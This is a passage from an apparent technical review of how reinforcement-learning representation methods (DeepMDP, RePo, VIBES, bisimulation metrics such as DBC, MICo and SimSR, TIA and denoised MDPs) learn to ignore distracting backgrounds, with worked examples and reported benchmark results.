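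The paper explains the failure with an encoder that copies the noise and ignores the dot. The noise is fixed within each sequence, so the next latent state equals the current one and the prediction error is zero. Because the noise differs between sequences, the latent states also vary enough to satisfy the loss terms that prevent collapse. The encoder therefore reaches the lowest possible loss without encoding anything about the dot. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) describes the same failure in general terms: the latent state identifies which trajectory it comes from, and the dynamics are lost.

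This makes predictable scenery more of a problem than the DeepMDP losses alone suggest, because any extra term that encourages varied representations also encourages the encoder to keep a fixed background. A reward loss would make the encoder keep the dot if reward depended on it, but it would not remove the noise. Another method in the 2022 comparison trained the encoder to infer the action taken between two frames. It found the dot under every kind of noise because the action was the dot's displacement, but it can miss useful things that the agent doesn't move.

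The preference for predictable features can also make an encoder drop features that the agent needs. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) points out that self-prediction does not favor keeping a feature that determines reward but changes unpredictably. DeepMDP's reward loss can make up for this. Suppose a lamp comes on at random and determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. Leaving the lamp out of the latent state gives an average reward error of 0.5, while recording it as 0 or 0.1 gives a transition error of only 0.05. If the two losses have equal weights, the total loss is lower when the encoder keeps the lamp.

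### RePo puts a limit on information from the image

Neither DeepMDP loss charges the encoder for information as such. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, introduce such a charge. They start from the information bottleneck, which they write in terms of mutual information I, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

maximise I(s; r | a) subject to I(s; o | a) < ε

RePo aims to learn latent states s that contain as much information as possible about the rewards r, given the actions a, but less than a fixed amount ε about the images o. Both quantities are impractical to compute, so RePo replaces each with a bound. For the rewards, it uses the log probability that a reward model assigns to the actual reward. For the images, it uses Dreamer's dynamics regulariser, which is the divergence between the encoder's estimate of the latent state and the latent dynamics model's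 prediction of it.

RePo is therefore roughly Dreamer without image reconstruction, but simply deleting the reconstruction term is known to work badly. RePo also adjusts the weight β automatically, raising it when the divergence exceeds ε and lowering it when the divergence falls below ε. It also controls how far each training step moves the forecast towards the encoder's estimate and the estimate towards the forecast. Zhu and colleagues found this balance especially important without reconstruction.

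A television in the background is one example. The dynamics model cannot predict the next picture on the screen, so a latent state that describes the picture always differs from the prediction. Leaving the television out of the latent state removes this error. Unpredictable features that help predict reward can stay, because they can improve the reward term by more than they worsen the next-state term.

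The argument assumes that irrelevant variation is unpredictable, which is true of a television that keeps changing channels but not of all scenery. If the background turns light or dark at random at every step, recording the shade adds a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, per step, and 34.7 over 50 steps. If the background is instead one of four still pictures, recording it adds a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.39, when the picture first appears and none afterwards, because the forecast already includes the picture. RePo therefore penalizes recording predictable scenery, unlike DeepMDP, but the penalty in this example is 25 times smaller than for the random background. The penalty disappears if the total stays below ε, because β then falls towards zero.

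Zhu and colleagues also report that the trained encoder is not invariant to large changes in the surroundings. They add a procedure that retrains only the image-processing part of the encoder in the new environment, mostly without reward labels, and leaves the policy and dynamics model unchanged.

### VIBES compares two predictions of the next latent state

Freed and colleagues also build on Dreamer and remove its decoder, but they replace it with a second predictor. They call their method VIBES, for Variational Inference for Bisimulation-based Encoded States. It maximises the expected sum, over time steps t, of

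ln q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − ln h(sₜ | everything before t) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first term is the log probability that the latent dynamics model assigns to the next latent state, given only the previous latent state and action. The middle term is the log probability that another network, called the adversary, assigns to the same state given all earlier images, actions and latent states. The last term scores the reward prediction. Training alternates between updating the adversary to predict as well as it can and updating the rest of the model with the adversary held fixed.

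If the adversary predicts better than the dynamics model, either the previous latent state left out something useful or the dynamics model is poor. Suppose the latent state contains the angles of the cheetah's legs but not their speeds. The adversary can infer the speeds from earlier images, so it will predict the next angles better. The encoder can close this gap by adding the speeds to the latent state. It could also close the gap by dropping the angles, but that would make the reward prediction less accurate.

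The encoder can drop a van in the background without increasing its loss. If the latent state contains the van's position but not its speed, the encoder can remove the resulting error in predicting the next latent state either by adding the speed or by leaving out the van. After either change, the objective doesn't push the encoder to change further.

The adversary also lets the encoder keep random scenery. When the background turns light or dark by chance, the full history doesn't help predict the next shade, so both predictors score equally badly and the difference between their scores is zero. VIBES therefore avoids the bias against unpredictable features that DeepMDP and RePo have, which is useful when such a feature matters for reward. But it also lacks their incentive to discard a flickering screen.

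The main theorem about the objective that VIBES maximises says the same in general form. If the adversary is perfect, the objective equals

C − Δ − M

C measures how well the full history predicts reward, and the environment and data fix its value. M is the error of the dynamics and reward models given the encoder's latent states. Δ is the information about the reward and the next latent state that the full history contains but the encoder leaves out of the current latent state. Training can improve the objective only by reducing Δ or M.

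If reward depends on a lamp that is on half the time, an encoder that drops the lamp adds ln 2 to Δ at every step. Keeping or dropping the street adds nothing to Δ, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the encoder discards distractors. DeepMDP bounds lost reward in terms of its own losses, but Freed and colleagues have no such result for Δ.

The adversary contributes nothing when the robot's motion is deterministic and fully visible. The history then determines the next latent state except for the noise that the encoder adds, so the adversary's best score is the same whatever the encoder does. Freed and colleagues expect the adversarial term to matter mainly when a distractor or a coarse image hides part of the robot. On the cheetah task, the adversary kept an advantage over the dynamics model throughout training, though that advantage shrank by a factor of about 15.

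The objective doesn't make the encoder discard scenery, so only the noise in the latent state limits how much it can keep. The state's 50 numbers form a vector of length 1, so their squares average 1/50, or 200 times the noise's variance of 0.0001. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives an upper limit of 25 · log₂(201), or about 191 bits per latent state.

That is far too little to store a picture of the street, but recording which of 88 backgrounds is present takes only 6.5 bits. The 18 numbers of the cheetah's state, at 8 bits each, would take 144 bits, which is still well within the limit. A trained encoder will not use its capacity so efficiently, and the real limit is probably tighter. Still, the capacity limit explains the loss of detailed scenery much better than it would explain the loss of a simple background label. The policy also receives a running summary of earlier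 latent states, in which faint traces of the background could accumulate. VIBES earned the highest average return of the methods that Freed and colleagues compared on the Distracting Control Suite, but their nearest-neighbour tests on the manipulation tasks still showed some influence of the background scene.

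## How does deep bisimulation for control make an encoder ignore the background?

Deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the encoder by comparing pairs of images. It estimates the distance between two images in the bisimulation metric and trains the encoder to place their latent states that far apart. The distance is 0 if the images differ only in their background. DeepMDP, RePo and VIBES instead train the encoder on how well a latent state predicts what follows it, and they penalize it little or not at all for encoding a background that never changes during an episode.

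The method builds on *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019), which tied the metric to a single policy and trained a network to estimate it for continuous states. Zhang and colleagues wanted a representation that a policy could use while it was still improving, whereas Castro wanted the distances themselves for a fixed policy. They replaced the network that turned two encoded images into a distance with the L1 distance between the latent states, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

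### One round of training

DBC learns from pairs of recorded steps, i and j. Each step consists of an image, the action the agent took, the reward and the next image. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the latent states of the two images, the encoder's loss is

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂( P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ) ) )²

The first term is the current distance between the latent states. The other two make up the target, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latent states. P̂ is the latent dynamics model, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Training treats the target as a fixed number, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving the two latent states closer together or further apart.

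P̂ predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the latent state. W₂ is a variant of the earth mover's distance in which the cost of moving earth grows with the square of the distance. It has a simple formula for Gaussians. If the entries vary independently,

W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖²

so the agent does not have to search for the cheapest way to move the earth.

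The policy comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC trains a policy together with two critics, networks that estimate the value of an action, and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. One round of DBC then goes as follows:

1. The agent encodes the current image, acts on the latent state and stores the step in a buffer that holds up to a million steps.
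2. It draws 128 steps from the buffer and shuffles a copy of them, which gives 128 random pairs.
3. SAC updates the critics and the policy. The critics' errors also change the encoder, but the policy's errors do not.
4. The encoder takes a training step on the loss above.
5. The dynamics model learns to predict the next latent state, and its errors change the encoder too.

Zhang and colleagues update these parts in turn because they found a single combined loss less stable.

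The reward therefore trains the encoder in two ways, through a reward-based distance and through value learning. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, also found a reward-prediction loss in DBC's published code. With that loss and the dynamics loss, DBC has both of DeepMDP's losses plus the metric loss, so if a trained DBC encoder ignores the street, the metric loss may not be the reason.

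### Two pairs of images

Suppose two frames show the cheetah in the same pose and motion in front of different streets, and the agent took the same action in both. The encoder places their latent states 3 apart. The rewards are equal, and if the dynamics model also predicts the same next latent state for both, the target distance is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. The loss is (3 − 0)² = 9, so training pulls the two latent states together.

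In another pair, two cheetahs run at the same speed, but one is about to trip. Their rewards are equal now, but their predicted next latent states are 2 apart, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the encoder places their current states 0.5 apart, the loss is (0.5 − 1.98)², or about 2.19, and training pushes those states apart. A difference in reward after the fall therefore also increases the distance between the poses that precede it, as it does in the exact metric.

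The target of 0 for the first pair depends on the dynamics model, which makes its predictions from latent states that still contain the street. If the background changes at random in every frame, the model cannot predict it, so both predictions are the same and the loss is 9. If the background is a still picture, the model can copy it into its predictions. If the picture affects only one entry of the latent state, the predicted next latent states are also 3 apart, so the target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and the loss is only 0.0009. The gradient that pulls the two latent states together is then a hundred times weaker than with the random background.

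The pull persists, however, because once the distance has fallen to 2.97, the target falls to 2.94, and so on. Each round removes 1% of the distance, so it takes 459 rounds to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. In DBC this pull comes entirely from the discount factor. The target multiplies the distance between next states by that factor, so a difference that never affects reward shrinks every round. DeepMDP's losses have no such pull against a permanent background.

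The speed also depends on how the encoder spreads the picture across the latent entries. The loss measures the distance between the current latent states with L1, but W₂ uses Euclidean distance. A difference of 3 in one entry is 3 under both, but a difference of 0.06 in each of 50 entries is 3 under L1 and only 0.42 under Euclidean distance, so the target drops to 0.42 at once. Differences that matter for the task shrink in the same way. Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, criticise this mismatch because it can make the learned distances inaccurate.

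### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine Control Suite environments, with ten random seeds each and three kinds of background: plain, drifting circles and Kinetics videos. They compared it with DeepMDP and with SLAC, an agent that learns a world model by reconstructing images. Two other baselines kept DBC's architecture but replaced the metric loss, one with reconstruction and the other with a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to tell the true future from false ones.

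SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. With the circles, DBC's returns held steady while the other methods' returns began to fall, and with the videos, DBC did substantially better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also trained their policy on Castro's encoder. Castro's method worked surprisingly well for control, given that it was designed for another purpose, but the policy learned more slowly than with DBC. These experiments did not include plain SAC, whose encoder learns from value alone, as a baseline.

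It was included in a driving test in the CARLA simulator. The agent had 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, to drive as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway among 20 other vehicles. Five cameras on the roof gave it a 300-degree view of 84 by 420 pixels. The agent earned 1 for each metre of progress and lost 1 for each 10,000 newton-seconds of impact. Steering also carried a penalty, up to 1 per step. The clouds, the time of day and the colours of other cars were distractors, but the positions of the cars were task-relevant. After 100,000 training steps, the averages over 100 episodes were:

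| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove furthest and steered least, and its final score was 46.8% above the next best method's. DeepMDP had the mildest crashes. DBC's advantage in distance is much larger than its standard error, but its 7-point lead over DeepMDP in success rate is less certain. That lead would have a standard error of about 5.7 points even if the 100 episodes were independent, and the comparison used only three seeds.

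Zhang and colleagues note that SAC did surprisingly well on the raw images, although it has no separate loss for the representation. The reconstruction and contrastive methods did poorly. Value learning alone may therefore have filtered out enough of the background to be useful, which makes SAC an important baseline for any claim about the metric loss. Luo and colleagues later included SAC in a much larger re-test, in which DBC came last of seven methods.

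### How the target departs from the metric

Chen and Pan, in *Learning Representations via a Robust Behavioral Metric for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that methods of this kind can lose accuracy when they replace a metric that is too hard to compute with an easier one, and again when they approximate the easier one with distances between latent states. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identify three such changes in DBC: it uses W₂ instead of the original earth mover's distance, mixes L1 with Euclidean distance, and relies on a learned dynamics model instead of the real dynamics. These changes violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists.

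Zhang and colleagues prove that the metric for a changing policy converges if the policy keeps improving. The proof needs this assumption because the distances can shrink from one round to the next when the policy changes. With the original metric they can only grow, because each round uses the action that separates two states most. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that the policy acts on the encoder's output, so a poor encoder can prevent the improvement that the proof assumes.

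Tying the metric to a policy also weakens the guarantee that it ignores distractors. Luo and colleagues show that the original metric always gives distance 0 to images that differ only in a distractor, but the policy-tied version does so only if the policy itself ignores the distractor. Even an optimal policy may not ignore it. If two routes are equally good, the policy can take one when the streets in the background are dark and the other when they are light, and the rewards along the way may then differ with the shade. A newly initialised policy will usually react to the background a little, because its random weights respond to everything in the latent state. The target distance then depends slightly on the background, which pushes the encoder to represent it. The target also doesn't match the current policy, since most of the steps in the buffer come from earlier policies.

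Random actions cause a further problem, because they can make DBC's loss push the encoder to keep a distractor. The policy-tied metric averages over the policy's possible actions before it compares two states, whereas DBC compares two individual steps in which the agent may have acted differently. Suppose two images show the same pose in front of different streets, and the agent pushed off in one and braked in the other. Their predicted next latent states will differ even if the dynamics model ignores the street. If these predictions are 1 apart in half of such image pairs and identical in the rest, the targets are 0.99 and 0, and a distance of 0.495 gives the smallest average loss. The encoder gives each image only one latent state, so it can create this distance only by encoding the street, which is all that differs between the images. SAC's bonus for random behaviour makes pairs with different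 actions more common.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the average difference between sampled rewards is always at least as large as the difference between average rewards. They consider the larger value better. In their example, two states each yield a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but through different actions. The average rewards are equal and the policy-tied metric puts the states at distance 0, although the policy behaves differently in them. Their version of the metric gives a distance of 2 / ((2 − γ)(4 − γ)), or about 0.66 for γ = 0.99.

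The larger number makes distractors harder to remove. Sampled rewards also differ by 0.5 on average between the first state and an exact copy of it in front of another street. The 2025 method keeps this difference out of the encoder by learning distances between state-action pairs. If the pose and action are the same, the rewards are too, so the target does not require the encoder to separate the two backgrounds. The method also learns how to weight the reward and the next state, whereas earlier methods fix the weights in advance. It raised returns on the Control Suite, but those tests used the default setting, so they do not show whether it removes more of the background.

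### Collapse and explosion

Like DeepMDP's losses, DBC's metric loss falls to zero if all rewards in the data are equal and the encoder maps every image to the same latent state. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse. It can sustain itself when rewards are sparse, because a policy acting on an uninformative latent state is even less likely to find reward. The original bisimulation metric is less vulnerable in principle, since it also depends on actions that the policy never takes.

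They also calculate how the spread of the latent states depends on reward. For deterministic transitions and a stable distribution of visited states, the average distance between two states is

average distance = average difference in reward / (1 − γ)

when the two parts of the target have weights 1 and γ, as in DBC. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is thus 100 times the average difference in reward. If the agent earns 1 on half of its steps and 0 on the rest, two random steps differ by 0.5 on average, and the average distance is 50. If it earns 1 on only one step in a thousand, the average difference is about 0.002 and the average distance about 0.2. In that case almost all states crowd together, and small errors in the dynamics model can hide the differences that remain.

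The opposite failure, embedding explosion, comes from the dynamics model. Suppose it predicts that two latent states move apart by 5% per step. The target is then 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395 times their current distance. If the encoder matches the target each round and the model keeps predicting 5% growth, the distance grows about 48-fold in 100 rounds. The true metric does not allow this, because with rewards between 0 and 1, no two states can be more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 apart. The final layer of DBC's image encoder keeps each of its 50 outputs between −1 and 1, which happens to give the same maximum L1 distance of 100. But this layer does not limit the dynamics model's predictions, so the targets can still exceed any distance the encoder can produce.

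Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong fix the explosion by projecting any latent vector or prediction that is too long back onto a ball whose diameter equals the metric's largest possible distance. They add two other training signals to counter collapse. One is an intrinsic reward, which the agent earns when the dynamics model predicts the next latent state badly. This creates differences in reward where the task provides none and encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The other signal trains the encoder so that a small network can infer the agent's action from two consecutive latent states. The network couldn't do this if the latent state were constant, and information about scenery that the agent cannot influence doesn't help it.

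The intrinsic reward can make the metric treat a distracting background as relevant. If an unpredictable background has already entered the latent state, it increases the prediction error and therefore the intrinsic reward. This reward has an upper limit and should fade as the model improves, but a background that changes at random never becomes predictable.

In a task where a cart balances a pole and the agent earns reward only when the pole is within 1% of the usual range of angles, DBC's latent vectors exploded and the agent failed, while the version with bounded vectors reached the maximum return. Its average distances also settled at the multiple of the reward difference that the formula predicts. Plain SAC solved this task too, but failed once random numbers were added to the state as distractors. The bounded version with intrinsic reward still succeeded. In a task where a weak car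 has to rock its way up a hill, DBC was unstable with intrinsic reward alone and needed the bound as well.

The image tests used the running cheetah and a sparse-reward version of the cart, each with and without background videos, with five seeds. The repaired method beat DBC in all four cases, and DBC made no progress on the sparse-reward cart with videos. The repaired method's gains over SAC were modest. On the cheetah, it did slightly worse than SAC with a plain background and learned only slightly faster with a video. An encoder trained by value learning evidently supported good control despite the videos.

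Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also bound how much errors in the dynamics model can distort the values. When γ and the weight on the next-state part of the metric are both 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the model's predictions can change a value by up to 19.8, on a scale from 0 to 100. A smaller weight makes the metric less sensitive to such errors, but also less sensitive to distant rewards. In their experiments, weights below γ worked surprisingly well. They suggest that the critics, which still use the full γ, may supply the information about distant rewards that the metric leaves out.

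*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* addresses collapse by replacing the difference between actual rewards with the difference between a learned reward model's predictions. Its theorem assumes that these predictions contain random errors, which prevent total collapse by keeping the metric from becoming zero everywhere. But distances that come only from prediction errors may not separate the states that matter.

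### MICo and SimSR

The earth mover's distance matches the next states of one image with those of another in the cheapest way. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, avoid this search by drawing the two next states independently and averaging the distance between them:

U(x, y) = |rₓ − r_y| + γ · E[ U(x′, y′) ]

Here rₓ and r_y are the average rewards under the current policy, and x′ and y′ are next states drawn under that policy. An agent can estimate U from recorded steps without assuming Gaussian distributions. The equation has the same form as an ordinary value function's, with pairs of states in place of states and differences in reward in place of rewards. Standard results on value learning therefore guarantee convergence for small problems if reward depends only on the state. If reward also depends on the action, sampling brings back the bias described above, and Castro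 and colleagues recommend distances between state-action pairs. For an exact calculation with 1,000 states and 10 actions, MICo reduces the computation by a factor of about 10,000.

Because MICo compares independent draws of the next state, it can give a state a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to either of two states that are 1 apart, each at distance 0 from itself. The earth mover's distance from the first state to itself is 0 because the two next-state distributions are identical. But two independent draws differ half the time, so MICo gives a distance of 0.5 · γ. Two images with the same pose but different streets can therefore have a positive distance even if the street is irrelevant. Zang and colleagues argue that this makes MICo prone to collapse.

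The encoder can still discard the street despite the positive distance. MICo measures latent distance from the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so a vector can have a positive distance from itself, set by its length. If the policy ignores the street, each of the two images is as far from the other as it is from itself. Two identical vectors of the right length fit these distances exactly, because the angle between them is 0. DBC's L1 distance can't represent these distances this way, because it is always 0 between identical vectors. Adding MICo's loss improved the scores of several agents on Atari games and of both SAC and DBC on the Control Suite, with five seeds per agent and environment.

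SimSR, the method of Zang and colleagues, keeps MICo's independent draws but scales every latent vector to length 1. The fixed length rules out explosion and keeps the scale of the rewards from dominating the representation. SimSR measures the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so every vector is at distance 0 from itself. The next latent states come either from the recorded next images or from a learned dynamics model.

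These properties prevent SimSR from matching its target exactly. Zang and colleagues prove that their update has the same fixed point as MICo's, but that fixed point contains positive self-distances whenever a state's future rewards are uncertain, which the cosine distance cannot represent. The cosine distance also never exceeds 2, while two states whose rewards always differ by 0.5 should be 50 apart at γ = 0.99. Zang and colleagues argue that zero self-distance makes collapse negligible, since at the fixed point two images share a latent state only if they have the same value. But if an agent has yet to find any reward, an encoder that maps all images to a single point on the sphere still has a loss of zero, because the rewards are equal everywhere.

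## How do task-informed abstraction and denoised MDPs separate distractors from the task?

A world model trained to reconstruct the whole image must encode the street behind the cheetah as well as the cheetah. Task-informed abstraction (TIA; Fu et al., 2021) keeps the reconstruction loss but splits the reconstruction between two world models. One learns the features that matter for reward, the other learns the rest, and the policy uses only the first. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du et al., 2022), named for Markov decision processes, also gives the background its own part of the latent state, but it separates features mainly by whether the agent's actions affect them. RePo and DBC have no separate component for the background.

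### Two world models and a mask

TIA trains two copies of Dreamer's world model side by side. The task model produces a latent state s⁺, and the distractor model produces a latent state s⁻. Both receive the images and the actions, and each has its own encoder, latent dynamics model and decoder. Each decoder draws a complete image, and a mask M blends the two:

final image = M · (task image) + (1 − M) · (distractor image)

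The mask M has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. If M is 0.9 at a pixel where the task decoder outputs a brightness of 0.8 and the distractor decoder outputs 0.2, the final brightness is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A small layer computes the mask from extra outputs of the two decoders, so nobody has to label which pixels belong to the robot.

At each time step, the task model is trained to maximise

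ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + ln q(r | s⁺) − β · KL⁺

and the distractor model to maximise

ln q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + λ_O · ln q(o | s⁻) − λ_R · max ln q(r | s⁻) − β · KL⁻

The first term in both objectives is the log probability of the real image o given the blended one, so the two models learn to reconstruct the image together. KL⁺ and KL⁻ are Dreamer's dynamics regulariser, applied to each model separately. The task model also learns to predict the reward r, as Dreamer does.

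The distractor model's objective has two further terms. The first, weighted by λ_O, trains it to reconstruct the entire image on its own, including the robot. Without this term, it could encode nothing and leave all the reconstruction to the task model. The second, weighted by λ_R, discourages it from encoding information that predicts reward. A separate network learns to predict the reward from s⁻, taking several training steps for each step of the distractor model, and the distractor model is trained to make those predictions worse. TIA therefore uses reward prediction to pull information into s⁺ and push it out of s⁻.

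The weight λ_R has to be large because the reward is a single number, while the image has 12,288 colour values. For the cheetah, λ_R is 20,000. Suppose s⁻ contains enough information to lower the squared error of the predicted reward by 0.01. With the unit-variance Gaussian that Fu and colleagues use, this adds 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 to the distractor model's loss. Raising the squared error of every colour value in the blended image by about 0.016 would add the same amount.

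The street stays out of s⁺ because the distractor model already reconstructs it, so encoding it in the task model as well would not improve the reconstruction. No term directly penalises the task model for encoding the street. Only the dynamics regulariser discourages traces of it in s⁺, and it hardly penalises scenery that is easy to predict.

### What TIA assumes

Fu and colleagues assume that both latent states contribute to the image, that reward depends only on s⁺, and that s⁻ contains no information about reward. They also assume that the two states evolve separately:

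p(s⁺′, s⁻′ | s⁺, s⁻, a) = p(s⁺′ | s⁺, a) · p(s⁻′ | s⁻, a)

Here a prime marks the next time step and a is the action. Traffic behind a simulated cheetah fits this well because neither affects the other, but a block that the robot can bump into does not. Fu and colleagues argue that the method tolerates weak interactions. If a distractor only passes in front of the target, the mask can handle the overlap, but an object that collides with the target affects the task and belongs in s⁺.

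The assumption about reward is weaker than it looks, because the adversary only tests the reward at the current step. A leg angle that will affect the cheetah's speed a moment later may be a poor predictor of its current speed, so the distractor model can store it with almost no penalty. The task model also benefits somewhat from storing the angle, because it helps predict the next speed.

### Two ways the split fails

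The balance between λ_O and λ_R is delicate. If the distractor model reconstructs the whole image, the task model stops representing the robot and the policy has nothing useful to act on. The policy's rewards are then close to random, so the adversary has nothing to detect and the failure sustains itself. The risk is greatest early in training, when an untrained policy earns little reward. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ_R and raising λ_O slowly.

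In the opposite failure, the distractor model captures nothing and the task model reconstructs the whole image. TIA then amounts to Dreamer with a smaller network. In a walker example, this kept the return in the low 400s. Increasing λ_O remedies this but makes the first failure more likely.

Fu and colleagues therefore set the weights task by task. On the Control Suite, λ_R is 20,000 or 30,000, and λ_O ranges from 0.25 for the walker to 2.5 for a finger that spins an object. One setting was enough for all the Atari games.

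Wang and colleagues found that TIA runs sometimes collapsed midway through training, even with the recommended settings. In many of these runs, the adversarial loss jumped at the same moment that the decoder stopped using s⁻. A few runs collapsed without such a jump, so the adversary may not be the only cause.

### Blocks, videos and Atari games

Fu and colleagues built ManyWorld, the environment in which Dreamer confused the blue block with a yellow distractor. The blocks look alike and can hide one another but never collide, and the images are 32 by 32 pixels. With one distractor block, Dreamer's return was 243 and TIA's was 246. With two, Dreamer's fell to 217 while TIA's stayed at 246. When the agents were trained with two distractors and tested with three, Dreamer scored 192 and TIA 233. When they were trained with only one and tested with three, TIA scored 186, slightly below Dreamer's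 198, so TIA needed some variety in the training distractors to learn a separation that generalized.

On the Control Suite with driving videos, the average returns over five seeds were:

| Task | Share of pixels replaced by video | Dreamer | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 77% | 184 | 596 |
| Walker Run | 63% | 520 | 625 |
| Cheetah Run | 83% | 326 | 557 |

The two agents had the same total number of parameters, so TIA's task model was only half the size of Dreamer's world model. With a plain background, Dreamer scored 728 on the walker and 876 on the cheetah, so TIA recovered about half of the score Dreamer lost to the video backgrounds on the walker and about 42% on the cheetah. The results varied a lot between seeds, and a two-tailed test gave p = 0.014 for the hopper but 0.052 and 0.061 for the other two tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute the variation to the large pool of 737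 videos, because the agent kept encountering scenes it had never seen. With only 16 videos, the cheetah results varied much less and TIA clearly outperformed Dreamer.

Tasks with very small moving parts, such as balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup, remained extremely hard for TIA, as they were for Dreamer with a video background.

White noise gave a different result. When it replaced the videos, Dreamer scored 755 on the cheetah and TIA 734, and the two were just as close on the other tasks. Dreamer probably coped because no short vector can describe thousands of independent pixels, so encoding a little of the noise hardly improves the drawing. A video can be compressed, which makes it worth encoding, and that is where a second model helps. (Neither agent kept its score when videos replaced the noise after training.)

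Fu and colleagues tested TIA on six Atari games, which they chose because world-model agents had done badly on them. TIA did substantially better than DreamerV2, an improved version of Dreamer. In *Demon Attack*, *Robotank* and *Yars Revenge*, it matched or beat two strong agents without world models, DQN and Rainbow, after half as many steps. In *Robotank*, the task decoder drew the crosshair and the enemy radar but left out much of the texture. However, TIA had 12 million more parameters than DreamerV2, because it added a distractor model to a task model as large as DreamerV2's 20-million-parameter world model. The choice of games also favours a method designed for clutter, so the result doesn't show how TIA would do across Atari as a whole.

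### The curtain, the bird, the weather and the plane

Wang and colleagues illustrate their approach with the example of a person opening a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and affects the reward. A bird is also controllable, since opening the curtain scares it away, but it doesn't affect the reward. The weather affects the reward, but the person can't control it. A distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant to the reward. They conclude that the person only needs to attend to the curtain, because opening it is the best plan in any weather.

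They apply the same classification to other methods, according to what each one keeps in the state that the policy reads:

| Feature | Dreamer | Bisimulation | TIA | Denoised MDP with two parts | Denoised MDP with three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Bird | Kept | Dropped | Depends on the image | Kept | Moved elsewhere |
| Weather | Kept | Kept | Kept | Moved elsewhere | Moved elsewhere |
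| Plane | Kept | Dropped | Depends on the image | Moved elsewhere | Moved elsewhere |

The entries describe what each method aims for. As the shrinking distances in DBC show, a trained encoder may fall short of them.

The weather is the unusual case. It affects reward, so it is not a distractor in the usual sense, and both bisimulation and TIA keep it. Wang and colleagues remove it from the policy's input under two conditions. It must evolve without influencing, or being influenced by, what the agent controls, and its effect on reward must simply add to the rest:

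r = r_x + r_y

Here r_x comes from the controllable features x and r_y from the uncontrollable features y. The expected return is the discounted sum of r_x plus the discounted sum of r_y, and no policy can change the second sum. For example, if sunshine adds 5 to the reward whatever the agent does, an action that earns 1 more than another does so in any weather.

The argument fails if the effects multiply. Suppose opening the curtain lets in light worth 5 on a sunny day and 0 on a cloudy one, but the effort carries a penalty of 2. Opening it gains 3 on a sunny day and loses 2 on a cloudy one, so the agent can't ignore the weather. The sunlight example itself is closer to multiplication than to addition, since a closed curtain blocks the sun on any day. Ignoring the weather is safe there only because opening the curtain carries no penalty.

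Multiplicative effects are common. A red traffic light changes the value of braking, and a sailor who ignores the wind will steer badly. In the formal scheme such features belong in x, although the agent doesn't control them. Liu, Huang and colleagues use the same four categories in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) say their theory shows that a policy needs all the features relevant to reward, including the uncontrollable ones. This conflicts less than it seems to with the position of Wang and colleagues, who drop uncontrollable, reward-relevant features only when their effect on reward is additive. A trained model may not separate additive effects from multiplicative ones correctly.

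### How the loss sorts the features

In the full version, a denoised MDP has a latent state with three parts:

- The forecast of x uses the previous x and the action.
- The forecast of y uses only the previous y, without the action.
- The forecast of z can use all three parts and the action, but z affects neither the reward nor the other parts.

A single decoder draws the image from all the parts together, and the predicted reward is the sum of one prediction from x and one from y. Many divisions would fit the data equally well. In the extreme case, x contains everything and the other parts are empty. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the division in which x reveals the least about the images. They train the model to minimise

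L = L_recon + α · (KL_x + β · KL_y + β · KL_z)

L_recon is the error in reconstructing the image and the reward. Each KL term is Dreamer's dynamics regulariser for one part of the state, so it measures how much new information from the image enters that part. The weight β is at most 1, and values below 1 penalise information in y and z less than information in x. For RoboDesk, a simulated robot at a desk, β is 0.125, so the same information is penalised eight times as heavily in x as in y or z.

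If α is 1, storing which of four still pictures is in the background adds a penalty of about 1.39 in x, as it did in RePo, but only 0.17 in y. The picture therefore belongs in y, where the decoder can still use it.

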